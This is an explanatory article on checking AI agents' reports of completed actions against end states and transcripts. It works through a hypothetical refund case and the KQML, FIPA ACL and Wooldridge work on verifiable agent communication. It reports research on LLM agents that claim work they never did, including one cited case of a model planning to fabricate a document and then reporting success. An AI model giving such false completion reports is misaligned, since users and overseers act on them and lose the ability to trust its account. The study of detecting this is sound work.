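# Checking AI agents' reports of completed actions against what happened

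## What a completion report says and what it can be checked against

A completion report is a message in which a software agent states that it has carried out an action or finished a task. The sender may be a trading program that notifies another firm's program that goods have shipped. Today it is often an LLM agent, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment service and then describes what it did. People and other programs act on these reports, for example by closing a ticket or starting the next job, so someone needs to be able to check whether they are true. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs exchange messages, began working on this problem in the 1990s. It matters again because LLM agents misreport their own work often enough that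 several research groups have measured how often.

### How an LLM agent produces a report

A language model produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns some of that text into action. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and an input format. When the model outputs a request for a tool, the harness extracts the arguments, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then outputs another request or a final answer. It receives each tool's description and results, but never the code behind it. Apart from what the user has written, those results are the model's only information about the current state of the outside world, and a result can be a single word.

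An agent's completion report is its final answer to the user. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, each turn ends with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which marks the end of the loop (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). The model generates this message the same way it generates everything else, and the loop Bolin describes has no step that compares it with the tool results, so the model can write it whether or not it added the file.

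A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed list of items. After a long job, the model may therefore write its report from that list, even if the harness has kept the full record.

The model writes the report, and the harness writes the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) builds its study of coding sessions on this difference, because the log is the only record of a session that the agent did not compose. But users often see only the final report, as *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a job in a fresh session also depends on records of earlier work, so a false sentence can become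 the next agent's starting assumption.

### The running example: order 1182

In a hypothetical case, a shop employee asks an LLM agent to refund order 1182 and email the customer. The model requests the refund tool, the harness runs the call, and the payment service returns "queued". The model never requests the email tool, but it ends its turn with the message "Refund issued and customer emailed." The customer's bank later rejects the refund.

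The refund claim in that message has some support, but the email claim has none. The agent called the tool and the payment service accepted the request, but the refund claim is still false because no money reached the customer.

Even the refund claim has several parts. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, breaks down the sentence "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline". A user who accepts it trusts that the agent called the email service, that the service returned three results, and that "about the deadline" describes them fairly. Any of these can be false while the others are true. "Refund issued" could likewise mean that the agent asked for a refund, that the payment service accepted the request, or that the customer got the money. Only the last of these is false here, but the employee will almost certainly read the report that way.

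A check made too early can also miss the failure. When the agent writes its report, the bank has not yet decided, so an employee who looked at the payment system right away would find the refund pending. By the time the bank rejects the refund, the loop has ended, and nothing in it prompts the model to withdraw the claim.

### End state, transcript and belief

Someone who doubts the message can compare it with the end state, which is the condition of the outside system (database, files, accounts) after the agent stops. Another possibility is the transcript, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. Or the doubter can ask what the agent itself believed when it wrote the message. For order 1182 the answers differ:

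| Claim | End state | Transcript | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refund issued" | False: the bank rejected it | Partial support: one call, with the result "queued" | Unknown |
| "Customer emailed" | False: no email went out | No support: no call to the email tool | Unknown |

The customer cares about the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a completion claim a "false success" when the end state contradicts it, as when an airline agent reports a $686 refund that the database has no record of. In AppWorld, one of the study's two test suites, agents make the claim by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field instead of in prose,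 and that field can also contradict the end state.

Checking the end state requires access to the right system at the right time, and it doesn't show who or what produced that state. Suppose the payment service automatically emails every customer whose refund enters the queue. If the agent reports "Customer emailed", the report would be true and the customer's inbox would confirm it, even if the agent had sent nothing and had no grounds for the claim.

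*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that reports work which the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the task succeeded. If an agent reports "customer emailed", meaning that it sent the email itself, and its transcript contains no call that sends one, the report is an overclaim. But the missing call proves that the agent sent no email only if the harness logs every call and the agent had no other way to send email. Some agents also hand parts of a job to subagents, and harnesses differ in how they store the subagents' activity. Smyth and colleagues had to merge those records into the transcript before they could measure overclaiming.

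The refund claim is harder to classify. "Queued" falls short of "issued" without flatly contradicting it. Yang and colleagues separate disputed claims into those that the evidence contradicts and those that go further than the evidence does, and they caution that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. If the bank had accepted the refund, the claim would have come true with the same evidence behind it.

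Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, put the comparison between report and transcript into a formula. Let x be the user's instruction, τ the record of execution and R the final report. Then φ_exec(x, τ) is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and 0 otherwise; φ_report(x, R) is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 otherwise. An agent's report is unfaithful in their sense when

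φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R).

For order 1182, the inequality is 0 < 1. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both sides and counts as faithful. The reverse inequality describes an agent that finished the job but didn't claim to, a case that Xu and colleagues leave aside. The formula treats the task as a single unit. If the agent had sent the email but the refund had still been stuck in the queue, the result would again be 0 < 1, even though half of the message would be true. When a report makes several claims, someone has to check each one separately.

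End state and transcript can also give different verdicts within a single test. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a customer-support agent that handles a refund. One check requires the end state to show a refund with the status "processed". Another requires certain tool calls, including one to the refund tool and one that sends a confirmation. On order 1182, the state check fails, while the tool-call check finds the refund call but not the confirmation. A tester who relied on tool calls alone would give the agent credit for the refund. *RUIBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate robots, similarly shows that an agent can execute each individual action successfully and still fail the task.

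Both of those checks grade the work without comparing the agent's message to it. If the agent had written "Refund queued, email not sent", its report would have been accurate, but the work would have scored just as badly. An agent can also do a job properly and report it inaccurately.

What the agent believed is a separate question, and usually the one people have in mind when they ask whether it lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. This definition separates honesty, which is whether a statement matches the speaker's belief, from accuracy, which is whether that belief matches the facts. The model that handled order 1182 may have taken "queued" to mean that the refund had gone through, in which case the refund claim was sincere but wrong.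 Or it may have represented the refund as pending and still written "issued". The tool calls and results are identical in both cases. The email claim is open to similar doubt, since the model may have lost track of an unfinished step or echoed the wording of the request.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, finds this ambiguity in agents that report success after making no progress. Their behaviour fits both misjudging the situation and reporting success as a default way to exit. Occasionally a transcript contains more evidence. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the model's reasoning text, which the user does not see, contains a plan to make up a document it could not find, and the final answer then reports success. This is strong evidence that the model did not simply misjudge the situation, though reasoning text is also model output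 and does not directly show what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Xu and colleagues accordingly draw no conclusion about deception from a mismatch between report and record.

### Speech acts, message types and observers

Older research on communicating agents takes much of its vocabulary from the philosophy of language. A speech act is, roughly, something a person does by saying something. Promising, asserting and asking are speech acts. Convincing is not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, since nobody can convince a listener just by announcing it. A speech act has a content and a force. "The door is shut", "Is the door shut?" and "Shut the door!" have the same content but differ in force,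 which is whether the speaker asserts it, asks about it or commands it. Some speech acts make their content true, as when a person with the right authority appoints a treasurer by saying so. Assertions don't, so an agent that writes "Refund issued" in its closing message does not issue the refund by writing it.

The tool call counts as a request for a refund once the harness sends it, regardless of any intention the model may have had. Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* gives a similar example from online shopping, where pressing "submit" counts as authorising a credit card charge whatever the buyer intends.

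A message type is a label that makes the force of a message explicit, so that the receiving program does not have to guess it. Common types are *inform*, *request* and *promise*. In Singh's account, a message consists of a sender, a receiver, a content and a type. The report on order 1182 would become two messages:

- inform(agent, employee, "refund issued")
- inform(agent, employee, "customer emailed")

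LLM agents mostly report in unlabelled prose, so a checker must first split the prose into claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use a language model to do this and to label each claim as an action, an action not taken, or an outcome. "Customer emailed" is an action claim. "Refund issued" is harder to classify because it could describe either an action or an outcome.

The semantics of a message type defines what an agent does, or commits to, by sending it. The semantics of *inform* could require that the content be true, that the sender believe it, or that the sender have good grounds for it. Singh, borrowing from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that a speaker implicitly claims all three with every communication. These claims correspond fairly well to the end state, the agent's belief and the transcript, since the transcript contains most of the grounds that an LLM agent could have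 had.

An agent conforms when it keeps to the semantics of the messages it sends. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) asks how anyone can determine whether a program that supposedly conforms to a communication standard actually does. In *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, Wooldridge (2000) calls a semantics "verifiable" only if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. This depends largely on what the observer can see. The customer with order 1182 has an inbox and a bank statement. The employee has the agent's message and perhaps a login to the payment system. Whoever operates the harness has the transcript, and only someone with access to the model itself could look inside it for anything like a belief.

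In a closed system, where one team builds every agent, the team can investigate a doubtful message by reading the code and the logs. The researchers of the 1990s wanted standards for open systems, above all for electronic commerce. Singh describes an open system as one whose agents come from several sources and serve different interests, and whose designers are free to build them as they like. A buyer's agent that receives the message "goods shipped" cannot inspect the seller's program, which the seller may have good commercial reasons to keep closed. If the two sides later disagree about whether the seller's agent broke the rules, they need a rule whose breach can be shown with evidence available to both. Singh therefore lists verifiability among the criteria that any semantics for agent messages must meet. The employee who receives "Refund issued and customer emailed" from an agent built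 on another company's model is in much the same position as the buyer, except that the shop may run the harness itself and would then have a transcript, which the buyer did not.

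## The 1990s standards: messages defined by the sender's beliefs

In the 1990s two groups tried to write shared rules for messages between agents, such as "goods shipped". The languages they produced, KQML and FIPA ACL, allow an agent to assert something only if it believes it. The idea came from philosophy, and computer scientists had built it into planning programs well before these standards existed.

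### From sincerity to a precondition

The philosopher John Searle, building on J. L. Austin's work on speech acts, listed conditions a speaker must meet to perform a speech act successfully. One is sincerity, which requires a speaker who asks for something to want it and a speaker who asserts something to believe it.

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, gave this condition a new job. A planning program of that period had a goal, a model of the world and a stock of operators, each with preconditions and effects. The program worked backwards from the goal, adding operators until every precondition held. To get John out of a room, for example, it needed a MOVE by John, which required him to be in the room and to want to leave. If he did not yet want to, the program planned a request. Cohen and Perrault defined informing as an operator of the same kind:

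- Precondition: SPEAKER BELIEVE PROP
- Effect: HEARER BELIEVE SPEAKER BELIEVE PROP

Every operator also requires that the agent want to perform it. The speaker's belief, which Searle treated as the mark of a sincere assertion, is now a precondition for planning the assertion.

The effect does not include the hearer believing PROP, because a hearer can understand an assertion and still reject it. A separate operator, CONVINCE, has that belief as its effect. Its only precondition is that the hearer believes that the speaker believes PROP, which Cohen and Perrault admit is too little to convince anyone in real life. They also point out that this definition oddly allows a speaker to lie, learn that the hearer now believes the lie, and then believe it because the hearer does.

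These definitions don't mention whether PROP is true. Cohen and Perrault left truth out on purpose because they wanted to explain why people say what they say, and people plan from what they believe. A traveller who announces that the train leaves from gate 8 does so because she thinks it does, even if it leaves from gate 9. That is a good reason to leave truth out of an explanation of speech, but a much weaker one for leaving it out of a rule that one company's agent has to follow when it reports to another company's agent.

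Cohen then rebuilt the theory with Hector Levesque in a logic of belief, goals and time. Their *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication* (1988) derived Searle's conditions on requesting from general principles of rational action. Their *Intention is choice with commitment* specified when an agent may drop a goal, and FIPA later cited the paper as close to its own logic. The central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it believes p is false now, wants p to be true later, and will not give p up until it believes that p is true, that p can never be true, or that its reason for wanting p has lapsed.

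In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Performatives in a Rationally Based Speech Act Theory*, defined speech acts as attempts. An attempt has an ultimate aim, which may fail, and a smaller result to which the speaker is committed. The ultimate aim of informing is that the hearer *know* p, where

KNOW(x, p) = p ∧ BEL(x, p),

that is, p is true and x believes it. Since nobody can know a falsehood, an agent that tells the shop employee "Refund issued" when no money has moved must miss this aim, however convincing it is. But it has still made the attempt, so an honest mistake counts as a failed attempt to inform and breaks no rule.

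### KQML

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, which the US defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. *KQML as an agent communication language* (Finin, Labrou and Mayfield, 1995) describes it as a message format and message-handling protocol for sharing knowledge at run time. The working group behind it wanted knowledge-based systems to exchange information with each other and with ordinary databases.

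A KQML message wraps its content in a message type called a performative. In an example from *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999), an agent called joe sends an *ask-one* message to a stock server to learn the price of IBM shares. The server answers with a *tell* message whose content is (PRICE IBM 14). KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so it would not detect a wrong price.

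For its first few years, KQML had only informal English definitions. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language speech-acts*, objected that two designers could not be sure they meant the same thing by the same message. For example, an agent that used *deny* on an earlier *tell* could mean either that it never sent the message or that it did not believe the content.

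Labrou and Finin later proposed formal conditions. Before agent A may *tell* B that X, A must believe X and know that B wants to know about it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes X, which also completes the exchange. The exchange about IBM is therefore complete once joe knows what the stock server believes the share price is, even if the server is wrong.

Smith and Cohen also analyzed completion reports. In their account, when agent y accepts a request to perform action a, y and the requester become a team with a joint persistent goal that y perform a. When y has finished, it asserts (DONE y a), "y has just done a". The requester drops the goal once it believes this, because belief is enough under the definition of a persistent goal. An employee who believes "Refund issued" will stop chasing the refund whether or not the money arrived, so a false report can do more harm than no report.

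Smith and Cohen assume that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent that wants another agent to believe p also wants the other agent to know p. They say that sincere agents can still be wrong. An agent can pass on a mistaken belief in good faith.

### FIPA's definition of inform

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) was a non-profit association of companies and universities, registered in Geneva. Its earliest members included telecoms firms such as Alcatel, British Telecom and France Télécom. FIPA wrote specifications so that agents from different makers could work together, including one for an agent communication language, FIPA ACL. KQML had grown through use, and its dialects often could not interoperate, while FIPA ACL had a single specification backed by an organisation.

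Much of the content came from France Télécom. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted the language of ARTIMIS, a dialogue system the company was demonstrating on a telephone directory of voice services. Their first definition of informing required the sender to believe the proposition and not to believe that the receiver already believed it. They then tightened the definition so that *inform*, *confirm* and *disconfirm* could never all fit the same situation, and FIPA adopted the tightened version.

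FIPA (2002) gives the definition in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*:

⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩

FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

RE: B_j φ

Here i is the sender, j the receiver and φ (phi) the proposition that i reports. FP stands for feasibility precondition, which is what must hold for i to send the message. RE stands for rational effect, which is what i hopes to achieve by sending it. The symbols read as follows:

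| Symbol | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| B_i φ | "i believes that φ" |
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | "and", "or", "not" |
| U_j φ | "j is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not" |
| Bif_j φ | "j believes φ or believes not-φ" (short for B_j φ ∨ B_j ¬φ) |
| Uif_j φ | "j leans towards φ or towards not-φ" (short for U_j φ ∨ U_j ¬φ) |

The full precondition is then that i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a belief or a leaning about φ either way. The rational effect is that j believes φ.

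The part about j's opinion keeps the message relevant. If i thinks that j already leans one way, i should send *confirm* or *disconfirm* instead, and if i thinks that j already believes φ, there is nothing to send. The sender does not have to investigate what j thinks. The formula only rules out a certain belief about j, so an agent that has no idea what j thinks satisfies this part automatically.

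The operator B follows KD45, a standard logic of belief. In KD45, an agent's beliefs are consistent, it believes everything that follows from them, and it is always right about what it does and does not believe. KD45 lacks the axiom B_i φ → φ ("if i believes φ, then φ is true"), which logicians add to describe knowledge. A conforming agent can therefore hold false beliefs about the world.

Labrou and colleagues explain that conformance depends only on the precondition, which is that the sender believes φ when it sends the message. The receiver does not have to end up believing φ.

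### The refund claim as φ

For order 1182, let i be the LLM agent, j the shop employee and φ the proposition "the refund for order 1182 has been issued", meaning that the customer has the money. The employee asked for the refund and has heard nothing since, so we assume the agent does not believe that the employee has an opinion on φ. The only remaining condition is B_i φ, which requires the agent to believe that the refund has been issued.

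| The agent believes that the refund | In fact the customer | Does "Refund issued" meet the belief condition? |
|---|---|---|
| has gone through | has no money | Yes |
| has gone through | has the money | Yes |
| is still pending | has no money | No |
| is still pending | has the money | No |

In the top row, the agent takes "queued" to mean "paid". Its report is false but complies with the definition of *inform*. For the bottom row, suppose instead that the payment service had already paid the customer and its "queued" status was out of date. The agent thinks the refund is still pending but writes "issued" anyway because that makes a tidier ending. The agent has violated the standard, even though its report is true and the employee comes to believe something true.

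The middle column never affects whether the agent conformed. An employee with full access to the bank's records could find out whether the customer was paid and still not know whether the agent had conformed. This is the right result for a definition of honesty, but it is almost useless to someone who wants to know whether the work is finished.

Under FIPA's definition of *inform*, the receiver may conclude that the sender believes φ and wants the receiver to believe it too. Whether the receiver then adopts the belief depends on its "trust in the sincerity and reliability of the sender". If the agent is sincere, the employee can infer from the words "Refund issued" that the agent believes the refund was issued. To infer that the refund was in fact issued, the employee also needs the agent to be reliable. Conformance to the standard supports the first inference at most. The definition doesn't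 require an agent to be reliable, for example by looking at the payment record before it reports.

### The Request protocol and inform-done

Single messages are of limited use without rules about which message may follow which. In the *Request Interaction Protocol*, FIPA (2002) fixed the order for the commonest case, in which an Initiator asks a Participant to do something:

1. The Initiator sends *request*, with a description of the action.
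2. The Participant sends *refuse* or *agree*. It can skip *agree* if, say, the action is very quick.
3. A Participant that has agreed must then send *failure* if its attempt fails, *inform-done* if it completes the request and only wants to say so, or *inform-result* if it also wants to pass on a result.

All the messages carry the same conversation identifier, so either side can later find the exchange in its records. The Initiator can cancel at any point, and the Participant answers the cancellation with *inform-done* or *failure* too.

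*Inform-done* is the direct predecessor of today's "task complete" message. In FIPA's diagram it is an ordinary *inform*, and its natural content is Done(a), which means "a has just taken place" in FIPA's logic. Done(a) is also the rational effect of a *request* for a, so the sender of an *inform-done* is telling the Initiator that what it wanted has happened. Because the message is an *inform*, the belief condition applies to it unchanged.

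The protocol's English wording is stricter than the definition of *inform*. A Participant is to send *inform-done* if it "successfully completes the request" and *failure* if it fails, so the correct message depends on what happened. On order 1182, the agent that sincerely but wrongly reports the refund as issued satisfies the definition of *inform* but sends the wrong message under the protocol. An outsider could show this from the bank's records. Labrou and colleagues similarly observed that agent conversations in general shift attention from an agent's internals to the messages that others can see it send, but they did not call this a conformance test.

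The meaning of *inform-done*, like that of "refund issued", depends largely on what *a* stands for. Here *a* could be submitting the refund, which was done once the service answered "queued", or returning the money, which had not been done. FIPA leaves the choice to the language the agents use for their content, so two agents could both follow the protocol and still understand the same *inform-done* differently.

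Slow actions also cause problems. After a "queued" response, an agent that understands the situation cannot send *inform-done* or *failure* about the customer's money, because the bank has not decided. It has to send *agree* and wait. FIPA lists asynchrony and unexpected termination among the issues the protocol does not address, so an Initiator that hears nothing after *agree* cannot tell whether the bank is slow or the agent has crashed. Current agent protocols add explicit task states to handle this.

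### Failure

*Failure* has its own definition in the library. An agent i that sends failure(j, a, φ) informs j of the following proposition, in which φ is now the reason for the failure:

(∃e) Single(e) ∧ Done(e, Feasible(a) ∧ I_i Done(a)) ∧ φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬I_i Done(a)

In plain English, the formula reads: "There is a single event e that has just taken place. Just before e, action a was feasible and i intended to do a. Now φ is true, a has not been done, and i no longer intends to do it." The event e is the attempt. The formula includes φ alongside the failure but does not make it the cause, and FIPA concedes that the causal link is only implied. An agent with no explanation can replace φ with the constant "true".

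After the bank's rejection, the correct message on order 1182 would be a *failure* with the refund as the action a and "the bank rejected the payment" as the reason φ. Under FIPA, the receiver of a *failure* is entitled to believe that the action has not been done, and that it is feasible or was when the sender tried it. The receiver of an *inform* is entitled only to conclusions about the sender's beliefs and wishes. Yet *failure* is formally defined as an *inform* with a long proposition, so by the formula alone the employee would learn only that the agent *believes* the refund was not made. FIPA doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that agents seldom gain by inventing failures, though an agent that gave up early could gain by blaming the bank.

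Neither of the negative messages fits the missing email. *Failure* requires an attempt, which the agent never made, and *refuse* requires the agent to believe that the action is not feasible, but sending an email was feasible. An agent that noticed the omission could send a plain *inform* with the content ¬Done(email), though it would be more sensible to send the email.

If the employee had asked for the refund and the email in a single request, *inform-done* would be correct only if both had happened. After a *failure*, the employee could tell whether the customer had been paid only from the stated reason.

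### Binding definitions without a test

FIPA calls these definitions normative. It requires agents to support only one message type, *not-understood*, but an agent that supports *inform* must implement it as defined, including the belief condition.

What that requires of a programmer is less clear. FIPA says its model is not a proposed design for agents, and that a goal or an intention may exist only implicitly, in the "programming assumptions of a simple Java or database agent". If the same holds for beliefs, a ten-line script that sends *inform-done* after every call to a payment service could count as believing that each payment went through. Labrou and colleagues expected most programmers to follow their intuitive sense of what a message type meant and ignore the formulas. As of spring 1998, they knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA ACL, so they could not check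 this expectation against actual use.

FIPA also acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it placed such cases outside the specification. In a market where the seller's agent can gain from saying "goods shipped" early, this excludes the case that worries the buyer most, though it may have been tolerable for a telephone directory.

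The annex that sets out the logic repeats that agents claiming to conform must behave as the definitions require. It then says that FIPA has not solved the problem of showing that a given agent does so, and leaves conformance testing to further work. By then, researchers were arguing that the belief condition itself was the obstacle.

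## 1998 to 2000: why belief conditions could not be tested

Wooldridge (1998) stated the testing problem precisely in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. The conformance problem is to decide whether a program π_i, whenever it sends a message in a communication language L_C, meets the requirements that the semantics of L_C places on the sender.

Checking the form of a message is trivial, since any parser can reject a malformed *inform*. Checking the meaning is harder because definitions like FIPA's put conditions on the sender. Wooldridge treats such a condition as a specification, like a requirement that a program never divide by zero. Conformance testing then becomes program verification, which means proving that the program believes φ whenever it sends inform(φ).

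To pose the problem for any language, Wooldridge describes a whole communication system as one mathematical object, which has 2n + 4 parts if there are n agents. Each agent supplies a program and a local state, which is roughly what it has in memory at that moment. The other parts include the communication language, a second language for stating conditions, and the interpretations that connect them. For order 1182, an interpretation turns

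inform(agent, employee, "refund issued")

into a condition on the agent. Under FIPA's definition, that condition is mainly B_agent("refund issued"). The agent conforms if its program satisfies the condition in the state from which it sends the message.

Wooldridge calls a framework verifiable if some procedure can always determine from an agent's program text whether the agent follows the communication language's semantics. The procedure should also run in polynomial time, so that it stays manageable as programs and messages get longer. KQML and the 1997 version of FIPA ACL both fail for several separate reasons, so removing one obstacle would have left the others.

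### Outsiders do not have the program

Wooldridge describes the checker as an independent observer, but the formal definition lets that observer read the agent's program. A buyer's agent that receives the message "goods shipped" cannot read the program of the seller's agent. Guerin and Pitt (2003), in *Verification and Compliance Testing*, later distinguished kinds of verification by what the checker can see, such as an agent's internals or only its observable behaviour. A belief condition is about internals, so even a complete record of what the seller's agent did would not show whether it met the condition.

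Singh had made a similar objection in 1998. A message can be viewed from the perspective of its sender, its receiver or society, meaning everyone else who can observe the exchange. Messages are public but the beliefs behind them are not, so a standard that defines messages by beliefs works only if agents can read each other's minds. Singh also called a standard useless if nobody can determine whether agents comply with it. If two firms disputed a "goods shipped" message, under FIPA's definition they would be arguing about what the seller's software believed when it sent the message.

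### A program does not determine its beliefs

Even if the seller hands over the source code, the buyer needs a way to work out from it what the program believes. In 1999 Wooldridge wrote that nobody knew how to do this for mental states of the kind FIPA used.

In the usual semantics for a logic of belief, B_i φ is true if φ is true in every "possible world" that agent i considers possible. Each model of the logic therefore includes a relation, R_i, that fixes which worlds those are. A logician can stipulate R_i, but someone with a payment script has to find it in the source code, which contains variables and instructions but no possible worlds. Agerri (2006), in a thesis on agent communication languages, objects that for such logics in general it is unclear what in a computer system the relation corresponds to.

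Singh considered simple ways to decide whether an agent that announces it is raining believes it. One rule would be that an agent believes only what it stores in a data structure labelled "beliefs". This would exclude most practical agents, which have no such structure. Even two agents with identical entries might act so differently, because of the rest of their code, that nobody could confidently say they had the same beliefs. But without an explicit structure, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Compliance would then depend on how the designer had documented the program, and a comment reading "this code is correct" would count as much as a proof.

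*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of an old program that a company wraps in an agent so that the program can exchange KQML or FIPA messages. Nothing defines when the program believes something, so nobody can prove that the messages it sends are sincere. LLM agents pose the same problem in a new form, and researchers have recently tried to get around it by using probes to look for beliefs in a model's internal states.

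### The logic is hard to decide

Even a full list of an agent's beliefs would not have settled every case. FIPA's logic contains full first-order logic, which can make statements about "all" and "some" things, and adds operators for belief, uncertainty and intention. Any logic that contains full first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether one statement follows from others. A FIPA agent by definition believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so to find out whether it believes φ, a checker may have to work out whether φ follows from everything else on the list. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017), which reviews the criticisms of both languages, reports that Wooldridge called the computational complexity of such checks a "major obstacle".

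Wooldridge also constructed two example languages for which conformance is decidable. One states its conditions in classical propositional logic, which combines simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". The other uses a propositional logic of knowledge that refers to the states of programs. For both, checking conformance is co-NP-complete. A single case in which the condition fails is a short proof of non-conformance, but proving conformance means ruling out every such case, and all known general methods can take exponentially long to do that. With 30 simple statements there are 2³⁰ combinations of true and false, about a billion, and each further statement doubles the number. Even so, software for such problems often handles the cases that come up in practice well.

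For completion reports, the logic is probably the smallest obstacle. "Refund issued" is one simple statement, and a checker who knew where an agent stored its beliefs could often just look it up. Faster logic software would not have helped a checker who could not identify the agent's beliefs.

### Defining knowledge by program states

In 1999 Wooldridge proposed a repair that replaces belief with a notion of knowledge that applies to any program, taken from the theory of distributed computing. The construction has four steps.

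1. The local state s_i of agent i is a pair: the point its program has reached, and the current values of its variables.
2. A global state g = (s_1, …, s_n) lists the local states of all n agents.
3. Two global states g and g′ are indistinguishable to agent i, written g ∼_i g′, if i has the same local state in both.
4. K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true in g if φ is true in every global state g′ such that g ∼_i g′.

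The relation ∼_i does the work that R_i did in the logic of belief, but nobody has to stipulate it, because it follows from the programs. Wooldridge then gives *inform* the condition

do_i(inform_{i,j}(φ)) ⇒ K_i φ,

that is, if agent i informs agent j of φ, then i knows φ. The language's other messages have conditions of the same kind. An agent may ask whether φ is true only if it does not already know the answer, and it may commit to doing something before a certain event only if it knows that it will.

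An agent knows φ in this sense if its local state rules out every possibility in which φ is false, even if it doesn't store φ anywhere. A program that holds a large number in memory therefore "knows" whether the number is prime, even if it never works this out. "Knows" here is closer in meaning to "has the information" than to the ordinary sense of the word.

Order 1182 shows how far this is from FIPA's condition. We can treat the payment service as a second agent and assume that it answers "settled" only after the customer has received the money. While its answer is "queued", the shop's agent has the same local state whether or not the customer has been paid, so it does not know that the refund has been issued. The table applies both conditions to the message "Refund issued", again assuming that the employee has no opinion yet.

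| Service's last answer | The agent believes the refund | The customer | Meets FIPA's condition? | Meets Wooldridge's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queued" | has gone through | has no money | Yes | No |
| "queued" | has gone through | has the money | Yes | No |
| "settled" | has gone through | has the money | Yes | Yes |
| "settled" | is still pending | has the money | No | Yes |

In the second row, the report is true but fails because the agent has no adequate grounds for it. In the last row, the message passes because the agent has adequate grounds, even though it misreads them. Wooldridge's condition therefore mostly tests the agent's evidence, which for an LLM agent is largely what the transcript contains, and no longer tests sincerity.

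Knowledge in this sense also implies truth. Every global state is indistinguishable from itself, so if φ is true in all the states that agent i cannot tell apart from the actual one, it is true in the actual one. An agent that sends a false *inform* therefore always violates Wooldridge's condition, even if it made an honest mistake. FIPA's logic of belief does not guarantee that what an agent believes is true.

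### The eight-line program

Wooldridge illustrates the method with a small program for agent i, which sends messages to agent j about its own variable x:

| Line | Instruction | Value of x when the line runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Set x to 5 | Not yet set |
| 1 | If x is 5, go to line 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Inform j that x is not 5 | Never runs |
| 3 | Promise j not to send "x > 6" until x is 7 | 5 |
| 4 | If x is greater than 6, go to line 7 | 5, then 6, then 7 |
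| 5 | Add 1 to x | 5, then 6 |
| 6 | Go to line 4 | 6, then 7 |
| 7 | Inform j that x is greater than 6 | 7 |

The program contains three messages. Line 2 would send a false message if it ran while x was 5, but line 1 always jumps over it in that case.

The promise in line 3 uses a message type called *refrain*, and KQML and FIPA ACL have nothing like it. An agent may send it only if it knows that it will keep the promise:

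K_i(¬do_i(inform_{i,j}(x > 6)) W (x = 7)).

Here W means "until", but does not imply that the awaited moment ever comes. If x never reached 7, the agent would never be allowed to send the message. The program meets this requirement. Only line 7 sends the message, and it runs only if the test in line 4 succeeds. Since x starts at 5 and rises by one each time, the first value to pass the test is 7.

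By line 7, x is 7. Wooldridge uses the rule that an agent knows the values of its own variables, (x_i = n) ⇒ K_i(x_i = n), so the agent knows that x is 7 and therefore greater than 6. No other agent can change x, because in this model an action changes only the memory of the agent that performs it.

A small bug would change the verdict. If line 4 tested for x > 5, the program would reach line 7 with x at 6. The message it then sent to j would be false and would break its promise.

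The full proof follows this reasoning in a logic of time and knowledge. The checker derives a formula from the program text, called the theory of the program, that describes every possible run. The checker then shows that the conditions on the messages follow from this formula, without having to judge what the program believes.

### Limits of the repair

The proof starts from the source code, so it does not help a buyer who cannot see the seller's program. Wooldridge solved the problem of attribution and made the logic easier to connect to real programs, but did not solve the problem of access.

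Unlike FIPA's condition, this one lets outsiders detect some violations without seeing any code. Because knowledge implies truth, an employee who learns from the bank that the refund failed can conclude that "Refund issued" broke the rule. But if the money did arrive, the employee still cannot tell whether the agent knew that it had or was just lucky.

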